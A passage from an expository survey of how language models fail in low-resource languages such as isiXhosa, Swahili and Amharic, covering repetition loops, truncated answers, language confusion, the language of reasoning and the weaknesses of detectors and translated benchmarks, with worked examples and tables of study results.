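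Other errors are less dramatic but harder to notice. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's work on translation for over 1,000 languages. Google's models often confused words that occur in similar contexts, so that "tiger" might become "miniature crocodile". Distilled models, small ones trained to imitate a larger one, were more likely to magnify noise in the training data. A distilled version of M2M with 330 million parameters hallucinated in 2.4% of low-resource translations, far less often than its 12-billion-parameter teacher, but it reproduced some of the teacher's toxic sentences word for word. Its developers had trained it on equal amounts of text for every language pair, which probably helped reduce hallucinations.

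### Loops in recent models

Direct evidence of loops in low-resource languages comes mainly from reasoning models. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) gave models mathematics problems in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the problem's language. Among the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, failures to produce proper output made up 0.7% when it reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the problem's language. The 11.3% covers all nine languages, including French and Chinese, and includes output failures other than loops. Barua and colleagues give endless repetition as an example of what goes wrong in the low-resource languages, Marathi, Telugu and Swahili.

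The problems were the same in both conditions, so most of the extra failures must come from writing at length in the other language. A version of Qwen3 8B solved 71.4% of a set of Swahili problems when it reasoned in English but only 21.2% when it reasoned in Swahili.

In *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 17 African languages, including Amharic, Yoruba, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They describe repetition as a common failure in such languages and measured it in Qwen3 1.7B. They interpret high repetition as a sign of loops, but the average rate of repeated phrases they report doesn't measure the share of answers that get stuck.

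Scarce data at a late stage of training may be enough to make a model repeat itself more. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that its developers converted to read and write single bytes. The model repeated itself more when it reasoned in Chinese, for which the conversion had used less training data. Chinese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of text on the web did not cause the repetition.

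Reasoning models can also express their uncertainty in words, which few of the models in the fallback experiments were trained to do. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b responded to a Swahili physics question about flashes of light on a screen. The model guessed that key terms might mean "current", "energy" or "intensity", and wrote that the question was confusing. In this one example, the reader can see that the model failed to understand the question, which a loop would not reveal.

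### Why answers stop early

An answer can end too soon because the model produces its end-of-text token. In an invented example, a model spreads a probability of 0.90 evenly over 20 words, so each gets 0.045, and the end-of-text token gets the remaining 0.10. Greedy decoding picks the end-of-text token because it is the most probable, and if this happens at the first step, the answer is empty. Ivgi and colleagues found that instruction-trained models were more likely than others to end their answers early. In their tasks, this was often the better outcome because the model had no more correct facts to give.

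A length limit can also cut off an answer that was going well, especially in a language with high fertility. At 1.3 tokens per word, a typical figure for English, 512 tokens hold about 394 words. At 6 tokens per word they hold about 85, which may not be enough for a recipe. Step-by-step reasoning makes this worse, since the intermediate steps usually count towards the same limit.

Liu and colleagues varied the limit. They had Qwen3 8B attempt each problem in the African languages 12 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. It solved 14.7% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 18.4% with 2,048 and 19.4% with 4,096. The limit evidently caused some failures, but the second doubling added only one percentage point, so most of the remaining failures must have had other causes.

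Sometimes the service that runs the model returns an error instead of an answer. Guerreiro and colleagues had this problem with ChatGPT, particularly for low-resource languages and less common scripts. It happened mostly with greedy decoding and still happened, but less often, under the default sampling settings. They don't give a cause. If a program records these errors as empty answers, they will be mistaken for failures of the model.

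A looping answer can also be truncated, because the repetition uses up the token limit before the model reaches its conclusion. Raising the limit would only make the loop longer. To distinguish a loop from a good answer that ran out of room, someone has to check whether the end of the text repeats.

### Detecting loops and truncation

Most loop detectors count n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. Liu and colleagues use the share that are repeats:

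repeat rate = 1 − (different n-grams ÷ all n-grams)

"Boil the beans" written three times has nine words and therefore eight two-word sequences, of which only three are different. Its repeat rate for n = 2 is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. Other studies use other measures:

| Study | What it measures | When it counts an answer as a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | 30-grams | One of them appears at least 20 times |
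| Guerreiro and colleagues | 4-grams | The most frequent one appears at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source |
| Liu and colleagues | 2-grams to 6-grams | No cutoff, only a rate |
| Ivgi and colleagues | Different tokens ÷ all tokens | No cutoff, only a score |

The share of answers counted as bad depends heavily on the definition. In *One Byte, One Token*, 11.9% of samples were bad by a broad definition that included stuttering and answers that hit the length limit. A stricter definition covering only loops and repeated whole sentences gave 4% to 6%, though the two figures are not directly comparable, according to the paper.

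Repetition checks can wrongly flag good answers that repeat themselves, such as song lyrics, lists and instructions with a recurring phrase. Guerreiro and colleagues' method avoids some of these errors by comparing the translation with the source text, since a refrain in the original should also be in the translation. A rule that requires a 30-gram to appear 20 times will rarely flag a good answer, but it will miss loops that are short or have just started. Counting n-grams also detects a loop late if, as *Circular Reasoning* found, the model repeats its ideas before it repeats its words.

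Detectors that count tokens are also unreliable for scripts that a tokenizer splits into bytes. The Amharic for "How are you?" can take 20 tokens, but only 13 are distinct because many letters share the same bytes. On the measure used by Ivgi and colleagues, the share of tokens that are distinct, it scores 0.65 and the English version scores 1, although neither repeats a word. The gap widens in longer texts. Human-written English of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. Because there are only 256 possible bytes, a text of 512 byte tokens can't score above 0.5, and a cutoff chosen for English would flag every such text as a loop.

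Counting characters avoids this but creates the opposite error. The Ge'ez script has over 200 letters, so Amharic text normally contains more distinct characters than text in Latin letters. So a cutoff suited to isiXhosa could miss a loop in Amharic.

The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. These programs store a repeated passage as a short reference to its first appearance, so an answer stuck in a loop has a very high ratio. But *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) points out that ordinary language also repeats itself, and that its longest repeated passages grow faster with text length than those in a random sequence. Long answers therefore tend to have higher ratios than short ones even when nothing is wrong. Amharic is also easier to compress because the Ge'ez script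 has recurring bytes. A cutoff for detecting loops therefore needs adjusting for both length and language.

The simplest check for truncation is the finish reason, a label many services return to show whether the model ended the answer itself or reached the length limit. The label doesn't distinguish a loop from a good answer that was too long, or an answer the model ended after three words from a complete one.

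Comparing an answer's length with that of a reference answer can catch these very short answers, but the two texts need a common unit. "How can I cook beans?" has five words and the isiXhosa version has three, so a perfect translation would look 40% too short by word count, and it could easily look too long by token count. A human-written answer in the same language is a safer reference, where one exists.

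### What replaces a loop

The usual remedy for loops is to change how the program picks tokens. A higher temperature makes sampling more random, and a repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that the answer already contains. Either can break the loop about the beans, but neither gives the model any information about which of the five new steps is right. If a penalty cuts the copy from 0.30 to 0.10, the program picks one of the five instead, and it is wrong four times out of five. The user then gets a varied, plausible recipe with a mistake that is harder to spot than a phrase repeated 50 times.

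Similarly, in the maze experiment, a higher temperature made the loops much shorter, but the network reached the goal only about as often as it would have by picking a corridor at random. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature of Pythia 12B, repeats fell and inventions rose. The model also gave fewer correct facts, because sampling sometimes skipped an answer that greedy decoding would have given. The study left repetition penalties to future work. Penalties could cause extra trouble in Amharic, where they might lower the probability of the byte that begins nearly every letter, leading to misspellings or characters from another script.

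Random choices don't always make answers worse. When Pipis and colleagues trained the network on walks that sometimes explored other corridors, a higher temperature improved its accuracy considerably, because it could try one corridor, come back and try another. A reasoning model may be able to recover from a wrong step in the same way. But the network still took 67.4 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 24.6. In a high-fertility language, such extra steps could use up the token limit.

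More training can reduce loops without relying on chance, but it may make the model less accurate on other tasks. In *One Byte, One Token*, training the model to favour clean answers over repetitive ones lowered the rate of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%, and a longer sequence of training lowered it to 0.2%. Accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7% in the process, and an additional stage of training raised it only to 92.7%.

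Liu and colleagues trained models to repeat themselves less and solve more problems. Their method uses two copies of the same model. One copy sees a problem only in an African language such as isiZulu and writes out its reasoning. The other also sees the English version with a worked solution, and calculates its own probabilities for each token the first copy wrote. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards those of the second. In Qwen3 1.7B, this lowered the repeat rate and raised the share of problems solved within 12 attempts from 9.1% to 15.5%. At least some of the repetition therefore happened because the model couldn't use an ability in the African languages that it had in English. The proportional gain was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, which went from 19.4% to 23.6% and still failed on more than three quarters of the problems.

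## Answers in the wrong language

When no isiXhosa word is a clearly likely continuation, the most probable next token may be English, which results in language confusion. Unlike a loop, an answer in the wrong language can still be correct, and useful to someone who reads English.

### Whole answers, lines and words

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, distinguish three types and give examples from real models:

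- Full-response confusion: Llama 3 70B replied to a Japanese request for an article on rowing with an article in English.
- Line-level confusion: Mixtral 8x7B began an answer about the uses of oil in Chinese and switched to German partway through a sentence on cooking.
- Word-level confusion: Command R put the English word "would" into a Korean sentence about safe websites.

Bilingual speakers also mix languages, which linguists call code-switching, but in ways that other bilinguals find natural. A Korean speaker may use an English technical term, and Japanese writers commonly write "AI" in Latin letters. A stray "would" in a Korean clause serves no purpose and sounds unnatural. Automatic checks can't reliably distinguish natural mixing from mistakes, so they sometimes count a normal loanword as an error.

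### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues built a benchmark with 15 languages. Nine use Latin letters (English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) and six use other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian). The benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts, where the user expects an answer in the language of the prompt, and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, where the user asks in English for an answer in another language, for example with "Respond in French".

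A program called fastText identifies the language of every line longer than four words. A separate check looks for stray words. In languages with a non-Latin script it searches for English dictionary words, and in languages with Latin letters it searches for characters from other scripts. An English word in an Indonesian sentence therefore goes unnoticed. The results are two pass rates:

line-level pass rate = answers with every line in the right language ÷ all answers

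word-level pass rate = answers with no line errors and no word errors ÷ answers with no line errors

Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a line in the wrong language and 4 of the other 80 contain a stray word. The line-level rate is 80% and the word-level rate is 76/80, or 95%. The word-level rate leaves out answers with line errors, so a model that answers almost everything in English can still have a high one. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 86.9% here and falls sharply when either rate is low.

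The table gives some of the results in percent. The word-level rates cover only the six languages with non-Latin scripts.

| Model | Lines, monolingual | Lines, cross-lingual | Words, monolingual | Words, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 | 97.9 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
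| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 98.4 | 93.8 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 99.7 | 98.1 |

Llama 3's pass rate was 0% on the Korean prompts and 31% on the German ones. Llama 3.1, which is the same size, scored 100% on both, so a developer can evidently fix most monolingual confusion from one version to the next. The best models still had trouble with complex prompts. GPT-4o's cross-lingual line-level pass rate was 97.4% on a set of simple prompts but 82.1% on a set of complex ones.

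None of the benchmark's 15 languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl cutoffs, and a 99% pass rate in Korean is weak evidence of how a model will perform in isiXhosa. Researchers still use the benchmark, partly because it is cheap to run. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) calls language confusion arguably a more fundamental measure than task performance, because nobody can judge the quality of an answer in the target language if the model didn't write one.

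For newer models, the results depend heavily on whether English words count as errors. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Across five sets of prompts, 96.7% of answers passed when English was allowed, but only 63.3% passed when any English word counted as an error. Under the stricter rule, even abbreviations and technical terms that most readers would accept count as errors.

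### How an answer changes language

Marchisio and colleagues examined Command R's next-token probabilities at the points where its answers switched language. They gave it 15 Chinese prompts, and English appeared in five of the answers, at nine points in total. They used nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 75%. That set averaged 3.6 tokens at the nine points and 1.6 elsewhere. Entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probabilities even out, averaged 1.23 at those points and 0.36 elsewhere. Nine switches in one model are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that language confusion begins where the probability is spread over several possible next tokens.

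Suppose a model is writing the isiXhosa bean recipe and needs the word *iimbotyi*, "beans" (the probabilities are again invented). Temperature T changes each probability as follows:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) ÷ Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 the program squares them and rescales them to add up to 1:

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
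| *iimbotyi* | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A second isiXhosa word | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "beans" | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| A third isiXhosa word | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In an answer with ten such points, the chance of at least one English word is 89% at the higher temperature and 76% at the lower one. A single English word can also make more English likely in the rest of the answer. In the training text, English words mostly follow other English words, so the model gives "until soft" a higher probability after "beans" than after *iimbotyi*.

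A lower temperature helps only when an isiXhosa word is the most probable choice. A model that is weaker in isiXhosa might spread a probability of 0.60 evenly over four isiXhosa words and assign the remaining 0.40 to the English word "beans". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then raises the probability of "beans" to 0.64, and greedy decoding picks it every time. The same arithmetic produces loops, with a repeated phrase in place of the English word.

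On the benchmark, Command R's monolingual word-level rate fell from 97.2% with greedy decoding to 86.5% at a temperature of 1. Beam search keeps several partial answers and returns the most probable one. Going from greedy decoding to beam search with ten partial answers raised the monolingual word-level rate from 97.8% to 99.0% but lowered the cross-lingual line-level rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. The cross-lingual rate may have fallen because the most probable complete answer was often in the wrong language.

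### Instruction training and examples

Uncertainty about the next word can't explain why Llama 3 answered so many German prompts in English. Marchisio and colleagues traced this to instruction training by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with the finished versions. The figures are monolingual line-level rates, averaged over Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese:

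| Model | Base | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |

The base versions of Llama almost always continued in the language of the prompt. They may have written it badly, since the pass rate doesn't measure quality, but they could produce it. To test whether English-centred training causes the switch, Marchisio and colleagues trained the base version of Command R themselves:

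| Command R base | Lines, monolingual | Lines, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| One example in the prompt | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| English instruction training | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| The same with 10% multilingual data | 98.3% | 78.2% |

Training only on English examples made monolingual confusion worse, and replacing a tenth of them with multilingual examples nearly eliminated it. Putting examples in the prompt helped the base model, which often translated a request instead of answering it. These examples were in languages other than the target, so they showed the model the kind of task but not which language to use. Adding one to the prompt of the finished Command R lowered its monolingual rate from 98.6% to 68.3%.

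In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem comes from the training objective, which rewards predicting the right next token but never explicitly penalises mixing languages. As evidence, they tracked two model families through pretraining and found that both purely Korean answers and ones mixed with other languages became steadily more probable. They then trained SmolLM2 1.7B and OLMo2 7B with ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers and penalises the unwanted one. The average share of OLMo2's sentences that were at least 90% Korean rose from 30.4% to 98.8% at a temperature of 1.2, and from 93.8% to 99.9% at 0.7.

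ORPO clearly works in Korean, but the evidence that a missing penalty causes the language confusion is weaker. As it learns Korean and English, a model should assign higher probability to text that mixes them, even if the probability of pure Korean rises more. The relevant measure is the gap between these probabilities. Ordinary training on Korean answers, with no penalty, did almost as well as ORPO, so a shortage of Korean examples could explain the confusion just as well.

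Choo and colleagues propose TLPO, which finds the first token in the wrong language, takes the 16 most probable candidates at that position, and shifts probability away from those that lead to the wrong language. With English allowed, the pass rate rose from 96.7% to 99.2%, while average accuracy on other tasks fell from 58.4% to 58.1%. Ordinary training on example answers reached nearly the same pass rate but cut accuracy to 50.7%, and ORPO cut it to 55.1%. Lee and colleagues had found no significant loss from ORPO, but they tested it only on Korean multiple-choice questions.

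### Which language takes over

A pass rate doesn't show which languages replaced the right one, or whether there was one intruder or several. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, propose Language Confusion Entropy to capture this. If p is the share of lines or words in each language, the formula is:

H = − Σ_expected (1 − p) · log p − Σ_unexpected p · log p

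If 80% of the lines in an answer to a Korean prompt are in Korean and the rest are in English, H is 0.37 with natural logarithms. If the rest are split evenly among four languages, H is 0.64. Both answers fail the line-level test, which doesn't distinguish between them.

On the benchmark's answers from eight models, line-level entropy had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the line-level pass rate, so the two measures mostly agree. Llama 3 again showed the most language confusion and GPT-4 Turbo the least. In the cross-lingual setting, however, entropy treats English as an expected language because the instruction is in English. An answer that is 90% English and 10% Korean therefore gets the same score as one with the proportions reversed, even though the user asked for Korean.

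Evidence from genuinely low-resource languages comes from a 2025 study by Mitrović, Kletz and colleagues, in *Are the LLMs Capable of Maintaining at Least the Language Genus?*. A genus is a group of closely related languages, such as Germanic or Slavic. The study used 200 questions in each of 137 languages and counted how often the answer was in the same genus as the question:

| Model | Answers in the same genus |
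|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 27.9% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 70.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 92.3% |

These scores include answers in the language of the question, so they can't show on their own whether a model that switches languages tends to switch to a related one. They also favor models that default to English, because an English answer to a German question stays within the Germanic family. When the models did switch, Llama 2 and Mixtral mostly used English, while Qwen varied more and often used Chinese. The language a model switches to therefore seems to depend more on which languages dominate its training data than on which are related to the language of the question.

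Apertus is a fully open model trained on text in about 1,800 languages, and around 40% of that text is not in English. Even so, it answered only about 60% of Javanese questions, and at most half of those in Quechuan languages, in the language of the question or a close relative. Among Turkic languages, models answered Turkish questions mostly in Turkish but often answered Kazakh ones in English. All of these models are small or old by current standards, so the figures probably overstate the problem in the best recent systems.

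### Requests that mix languages

Recent commercial models rarely answer in the wrong language when the user names one, but they often do when they have to infer it. *Evaluating LLMs' Language Confusion in Code-switching Context* (Oh, Yoo and Oh, 2025) reported that leading models were highly inconsistent on prompts that mixed English and Korean. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller version of the test, with two parts. The simple part uses sentences with the grammar of one language and some nouns from the other, such as an English question with the term "warm-up set" in Korean. Native speakers expected an answer in the language of the grammar. The complex part pairs an instruction in one language with a text in the other.

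The five models answered in the expected language 61% to 86% of the time in the simple part and 58% to 68% in the complex part. With an explicit instruction such as "Respond in Korean", all of them almost always used the right language, so they could write both languages. Most errors were answers in another language when English was expected. When an English question contained Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro answered in English only 21.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24.4%. With Chinese nouns, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 8.8% of the time.

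Superficial features of the prompt predicted the language of the answer. A Korean answer was more likely when the prompt had a larger share of Korean letters or ended with a Korean word. Stating the rule in the system prompt raised Gemini's rate to 96.5% but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. These errors don't come from poor language skills, and they show that models that answer in the wrong language are not always defaulting to the one they know best.

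### The language of reasoning

Reasoning models can also write their intermediate steps in one language and their answer in another. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on mathematics and science problems in 11 languages. The models often failed to reason in the language they were told to use. DeepSeek's distilled R1 model with 32 billion parameters reasoned almost entirely in English when told to use French, and mostly in Chinese when told to use Japanese.

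To force the language, Qi and colleagues began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the user's language that promised to continue in it. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages over all 11 languages changed as follows:

| Problems | Reasoning in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
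| School mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |

Forcing models to use a particular language lowered accuracy only on the harder problems. Accuracy in a low-resource language can fall by more than the average, as Barua and colleagues' Swahili results show.

Models may also leave the language when the problems get harder. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models problems at four levels of difficulty, with instructions to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model changed between the easiest level, school mathematics, and the next, which goes up to university level:

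| Language | Reasoning in that language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |

The model did better on harder problems, apparently because it had stopped reasoning in Swahili, Telugu or Bengali. But the two levels contain different problems. School problems may use more everyday language, which would make them harder to understand in Swahili whatever language the model reasons in. Barua and colleagues changed only the language, which gives better evidence, and their results support the same explanation.

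The 7-billion-parameter model's final answers also switched out of Swahili, with only 1.6% still in Swahili at the second level. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when the problem was in Arabic, but for each of the eight languages, at least 90% of its final answers were in the requested language, even at the hardest level. A user who needs only the answer loses nothing when the model reasons in another language.

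Three studies suggest that how much performance a model loses by reasoning in the user's language depends on the model and its training. *DeepSEA* (2026) found that reasoning in English was at least as accurate as reasoning in the language of the question, with the widest gap in low-resource languages. For one frontier model, the gap almost disappeared on school mathematics. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, a prompt that enforced the native language lowered scores by 2.17 points on average, while enforcement combined with extra training raised them by 2.02. *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (2026) reports that training doubled or tripled scores for reasoning in the target language. When the trained 4-billion-parameter model could use any language, it still switched away from the target language about 40% of the time.

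Models that can choose which language to reason in don't always choose English. *x1* (2026) describes models trained to make this choice. They reasoned in the user's language more often when it was one the original model had done badly in, such as Bengali, Swahili or Thai. One possible explanation is that some questions depend on knowledge the model learned from text in that language. This is less convincing for mathematics, and how often the models chose a language doesn't show whether it was a good choice.

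Developers can also reward a model for staying in one language during training. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 were trained this way to stop their reasoning from switching languages. Reasoning in a single language is easier to read, but that language isn't necessarily the user's.

### When English is a sensible fallback

Benchmarks count even a good English answer to a Swahili question as an error. The answer's value to the user depends on whether they read English and how well the model could have answered in Swahili. Llama 3's English replies to German prompts were plainly a fault, because its base version continued German text in German and a later version answered every German prompt in German.

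Answering in English is easier to justify when the model writes the target language badly. If it is likely to choose the wrong isiXhosa word in an answer about a medicine's dose, a correct English answer is safer for someone who can read it or get it translated, but useless to someone who can do neither. The model could at least add a short note in isiXhosa explaining the switch. Writing the answer in isiXhosa and keeping only the uncertain terms in English may be better still.

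Suppressing English altogether lowers accuracy even in high-resource languages. When Choo and colleagues used TLPO to train their models to avoid every English word, the strict pass rate rose from 63.3% to 77.6%, but accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. Removing other stray languages had barely lowered accuracy. Choo and colleagues suggest that forbidding English interferes with knowledge the models hold mainly in that language.

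Reasoning in English and answering in the user's language avoids much of this trade-off, if the model can write the answer well. The objection is that the user can't check the reasoning. Qi and colleagues and *MET* both treat readable reasoning as important for oversight. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on Greek, goes further and argues that the reasoning is itself the product, so reasoning in English is a defect even when the answer is right. That is persuasive for a teaching tool, where the student needs to follow the steps, but less so when the user only wants a fact, such as how long to boil beans.

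There is little evidence about whether speakers of low-resource languages would prefer an answer in their own language or in English. In a test by Oh and colleagues, native speakers of English and Korean rated an answer in the wrong language as uncomfortable or worse for over 92% of the simple prompts. But the models they judged write both languages well. A fairer test for isiXhosa would show speakers an English answer and an isiXhosa answer from the same model and ask which they prefer.

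## Measuring degradation when the measuring tools are weak too

To measure how much worse a model is in isiXhosa than in English, researchers give it prompts in both languages and compare its answers. They often use software for most of this work. A translation program supplies the isiXhosa prompts, a language detector checks the answers for surface failures, and a second language model grades their content. These programs were also trained on little isiXhosa text, and their errors can make the tested model look better or worse than it is.

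### Where the prompts come from

The cheapest prompts are English ones put through a translation program. If the translation is bad enough, a model may fail on a question that a native speaker couldn't answer either. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025), in *LAG-MMLU*, measured this effect for Latvian. They took 112 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and translated them with a free online service. A fluent speaker then corrected errors that could mislead a reader. A native speaker also translated the questions into Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers, mainly in Kenya's Kilifi County. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

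| Model | English | Latvian, machine-translated | Latvian, corrected | Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 87.5 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 64.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6 | 73.2 | 78.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1 | 72.3 | 75.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.9 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 76.8 | 58.0 | 57.1 | 34.8 |
| Average | 83.6 | 71.3 | 74.3 | 47.6 |

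The corrections raised the average Latvian score by 3.0 points and narrowed the gap with English from 12.3 points to 9.3. If that change is real, bad translation caused about a quarter of the original gap. But the rise was not statistically significant, and Mistral's score fell slightly. Etori and colleagues conclude that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language like Latvian. The models did rank in the same order on both versions. A possible error of three points is harder to accept when the goal is to measure a 12-point gap with English.

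Giriama has no such comparison because translation systems kept mistaking it for Swahili. The Giriama questions also had no formal quality control, and the language may lack established words for terms such as "neurotransmitters". Some of the 36-point gap with English may therefore come from the translation. Some may also arise because models are more likely to have seen the original English questions in training.

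A question can remain unsuitable after its language is corrected. One of the 112 asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to a nursery rhyme (the answer is "blue"). The Latvian editor fixed the wording and the grammatical endings of the options, but someone who has never heard the English rhyme still can't know the answer.

Native speakers can write questions that people would ask in their language. For *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) hired 29 of them to write 548 questions in 12 low-resource languages, including Afar, Fijian, Kirundi, Tswana and Wolof. For 11 languages with more text online, workers and some of the researchers collected 923 questions from community forums. All the questions are culturally specific, meaning speakers of the language are more likely than others to ask them. They cover subjects such as local traditions, laws and history, and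 need answers of a paragraph or more.

Native questions make comparison with English harder, because a poor answer may be due to an obscure topic rather than the language. Arora and colleagues therefore added 51 questions that don't depend on culture and translated them from English into the other 22 languages. GPT-4 Turbo did the translation for all but three of the languages. It translated the questions into Afar, which none of the models in the study could write reliably, so the controls may be least reliable in the languages where models perform worst.

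The native questions also differ in form. Forum users often explain their situation before asking, so the forum questions average 254 bytes and the commissioned ones 75. A difference in scores between German and Wolof therefore reflects both the language and the kind of question.

### A combined check for surface failures

Arora and colleagues gave seven models the questions with no further instructions, used greedy decoding and set a limit of 2,048 tokens. An answer passed if it was in the language of the question, had no sequence of 20 tokens that appeared at least four times, and wasn't empty because of a service error. The figures below are percentages, averaged so that each language counts equally:

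| Model | Wrong language | Repetition | No surface failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.6 | 0.3 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.5 | 1.5 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 2.8 | 92.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 32.6 | 12.7 | 57.8 |
| Aya 13B | 21.6 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |

The seventh model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had the lowest rates of wrong-language answers (0.81%) and repetition (0.05%). However, it returned a service error for many questions in low-resource languages, including Faroese, Tongan and Tswana, and a missing answer is neither repetitive nor in the wrong language. On the combined measure, it did worse than Claude 3 Opus and both GPT-4 models. Llama 3's low repetition rate is similarly misleading, because it rarely answered in any language but English or Spanish.

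The averages also hide large differences between languages. In Afar, most models answered in the right language only 24% to 32% of the time. Aya reached 36%, but many of its answers were repetitive. Mixtral and Aya were also weak in Faroese, Tongan and Tswana. The samples are small, with 25 culturally specific questions in Afar and 10 in Tongan, so one answer can change the Tongan rate by ten percentage points.

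Wrong-language answers can have different causes, which the combined score doesn't separate. In low-resource languages, 31% of Mixtral's responses contained words such as "sorry", "apologize" or "understand", often in statements that it couldn't read the question. None of its responses in high-resource languages did. Llama 3 gave the English name of the user's language in 38% of its responses, as in "I see you're speaking in Balochi!", so it had often identified the language and still answered in English.

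Although these models are now old, the study's revised version, *CaLMQA* (2025), still found that even the best models it tested gave repetitive answers and answers in the wrong language, especially in low-resource languages.

### When the detector is wrong

Arora and colleagues first tested their two language detectors on the questions, whose languages they already knew. For most languages, the detectors identified 90% to 100% of the questions correctly. Neither detector was reliable for Balochi, Hiligaynon, Kirundi or Papiamento, so a third of the low-resource languages have no surface score. If models also write these languages badly, the averages above are too favourable.

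Even a fairly accurate detector can distort the results. Suppose that 12 of 100 answers are truly in the wrong language, and that the detector catches all 12 but mislabels 8% of the correct ones. It flags about 7 of the 88 good answers as well, so it reports 19 failures instead of 12. The general formula is:

reported rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate of wrong-language answers, s is the share of them that the detector catches, and f is the share of correct answers that it mislabels. With s at 100% and f at 8%, the results are:

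| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged answers that are fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 89% |
| 12% | 19.0% | 37% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 7% |

The distortion is greatest for models that make few mistakes. If the same detector never mislabels English, a model that always uses the right language will appear to fail 8% of the time in isiXhosa and never in English. In the study by Arora and colleagues, false alarms in a few percent of answers would explain all of Claude 3 Opus's 4.6% wrong-language rate. The false-alarm rate may be lower for answers than it was in the test on questions, because answers are usually longer, which makes their language easier to identify.

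If s and f are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

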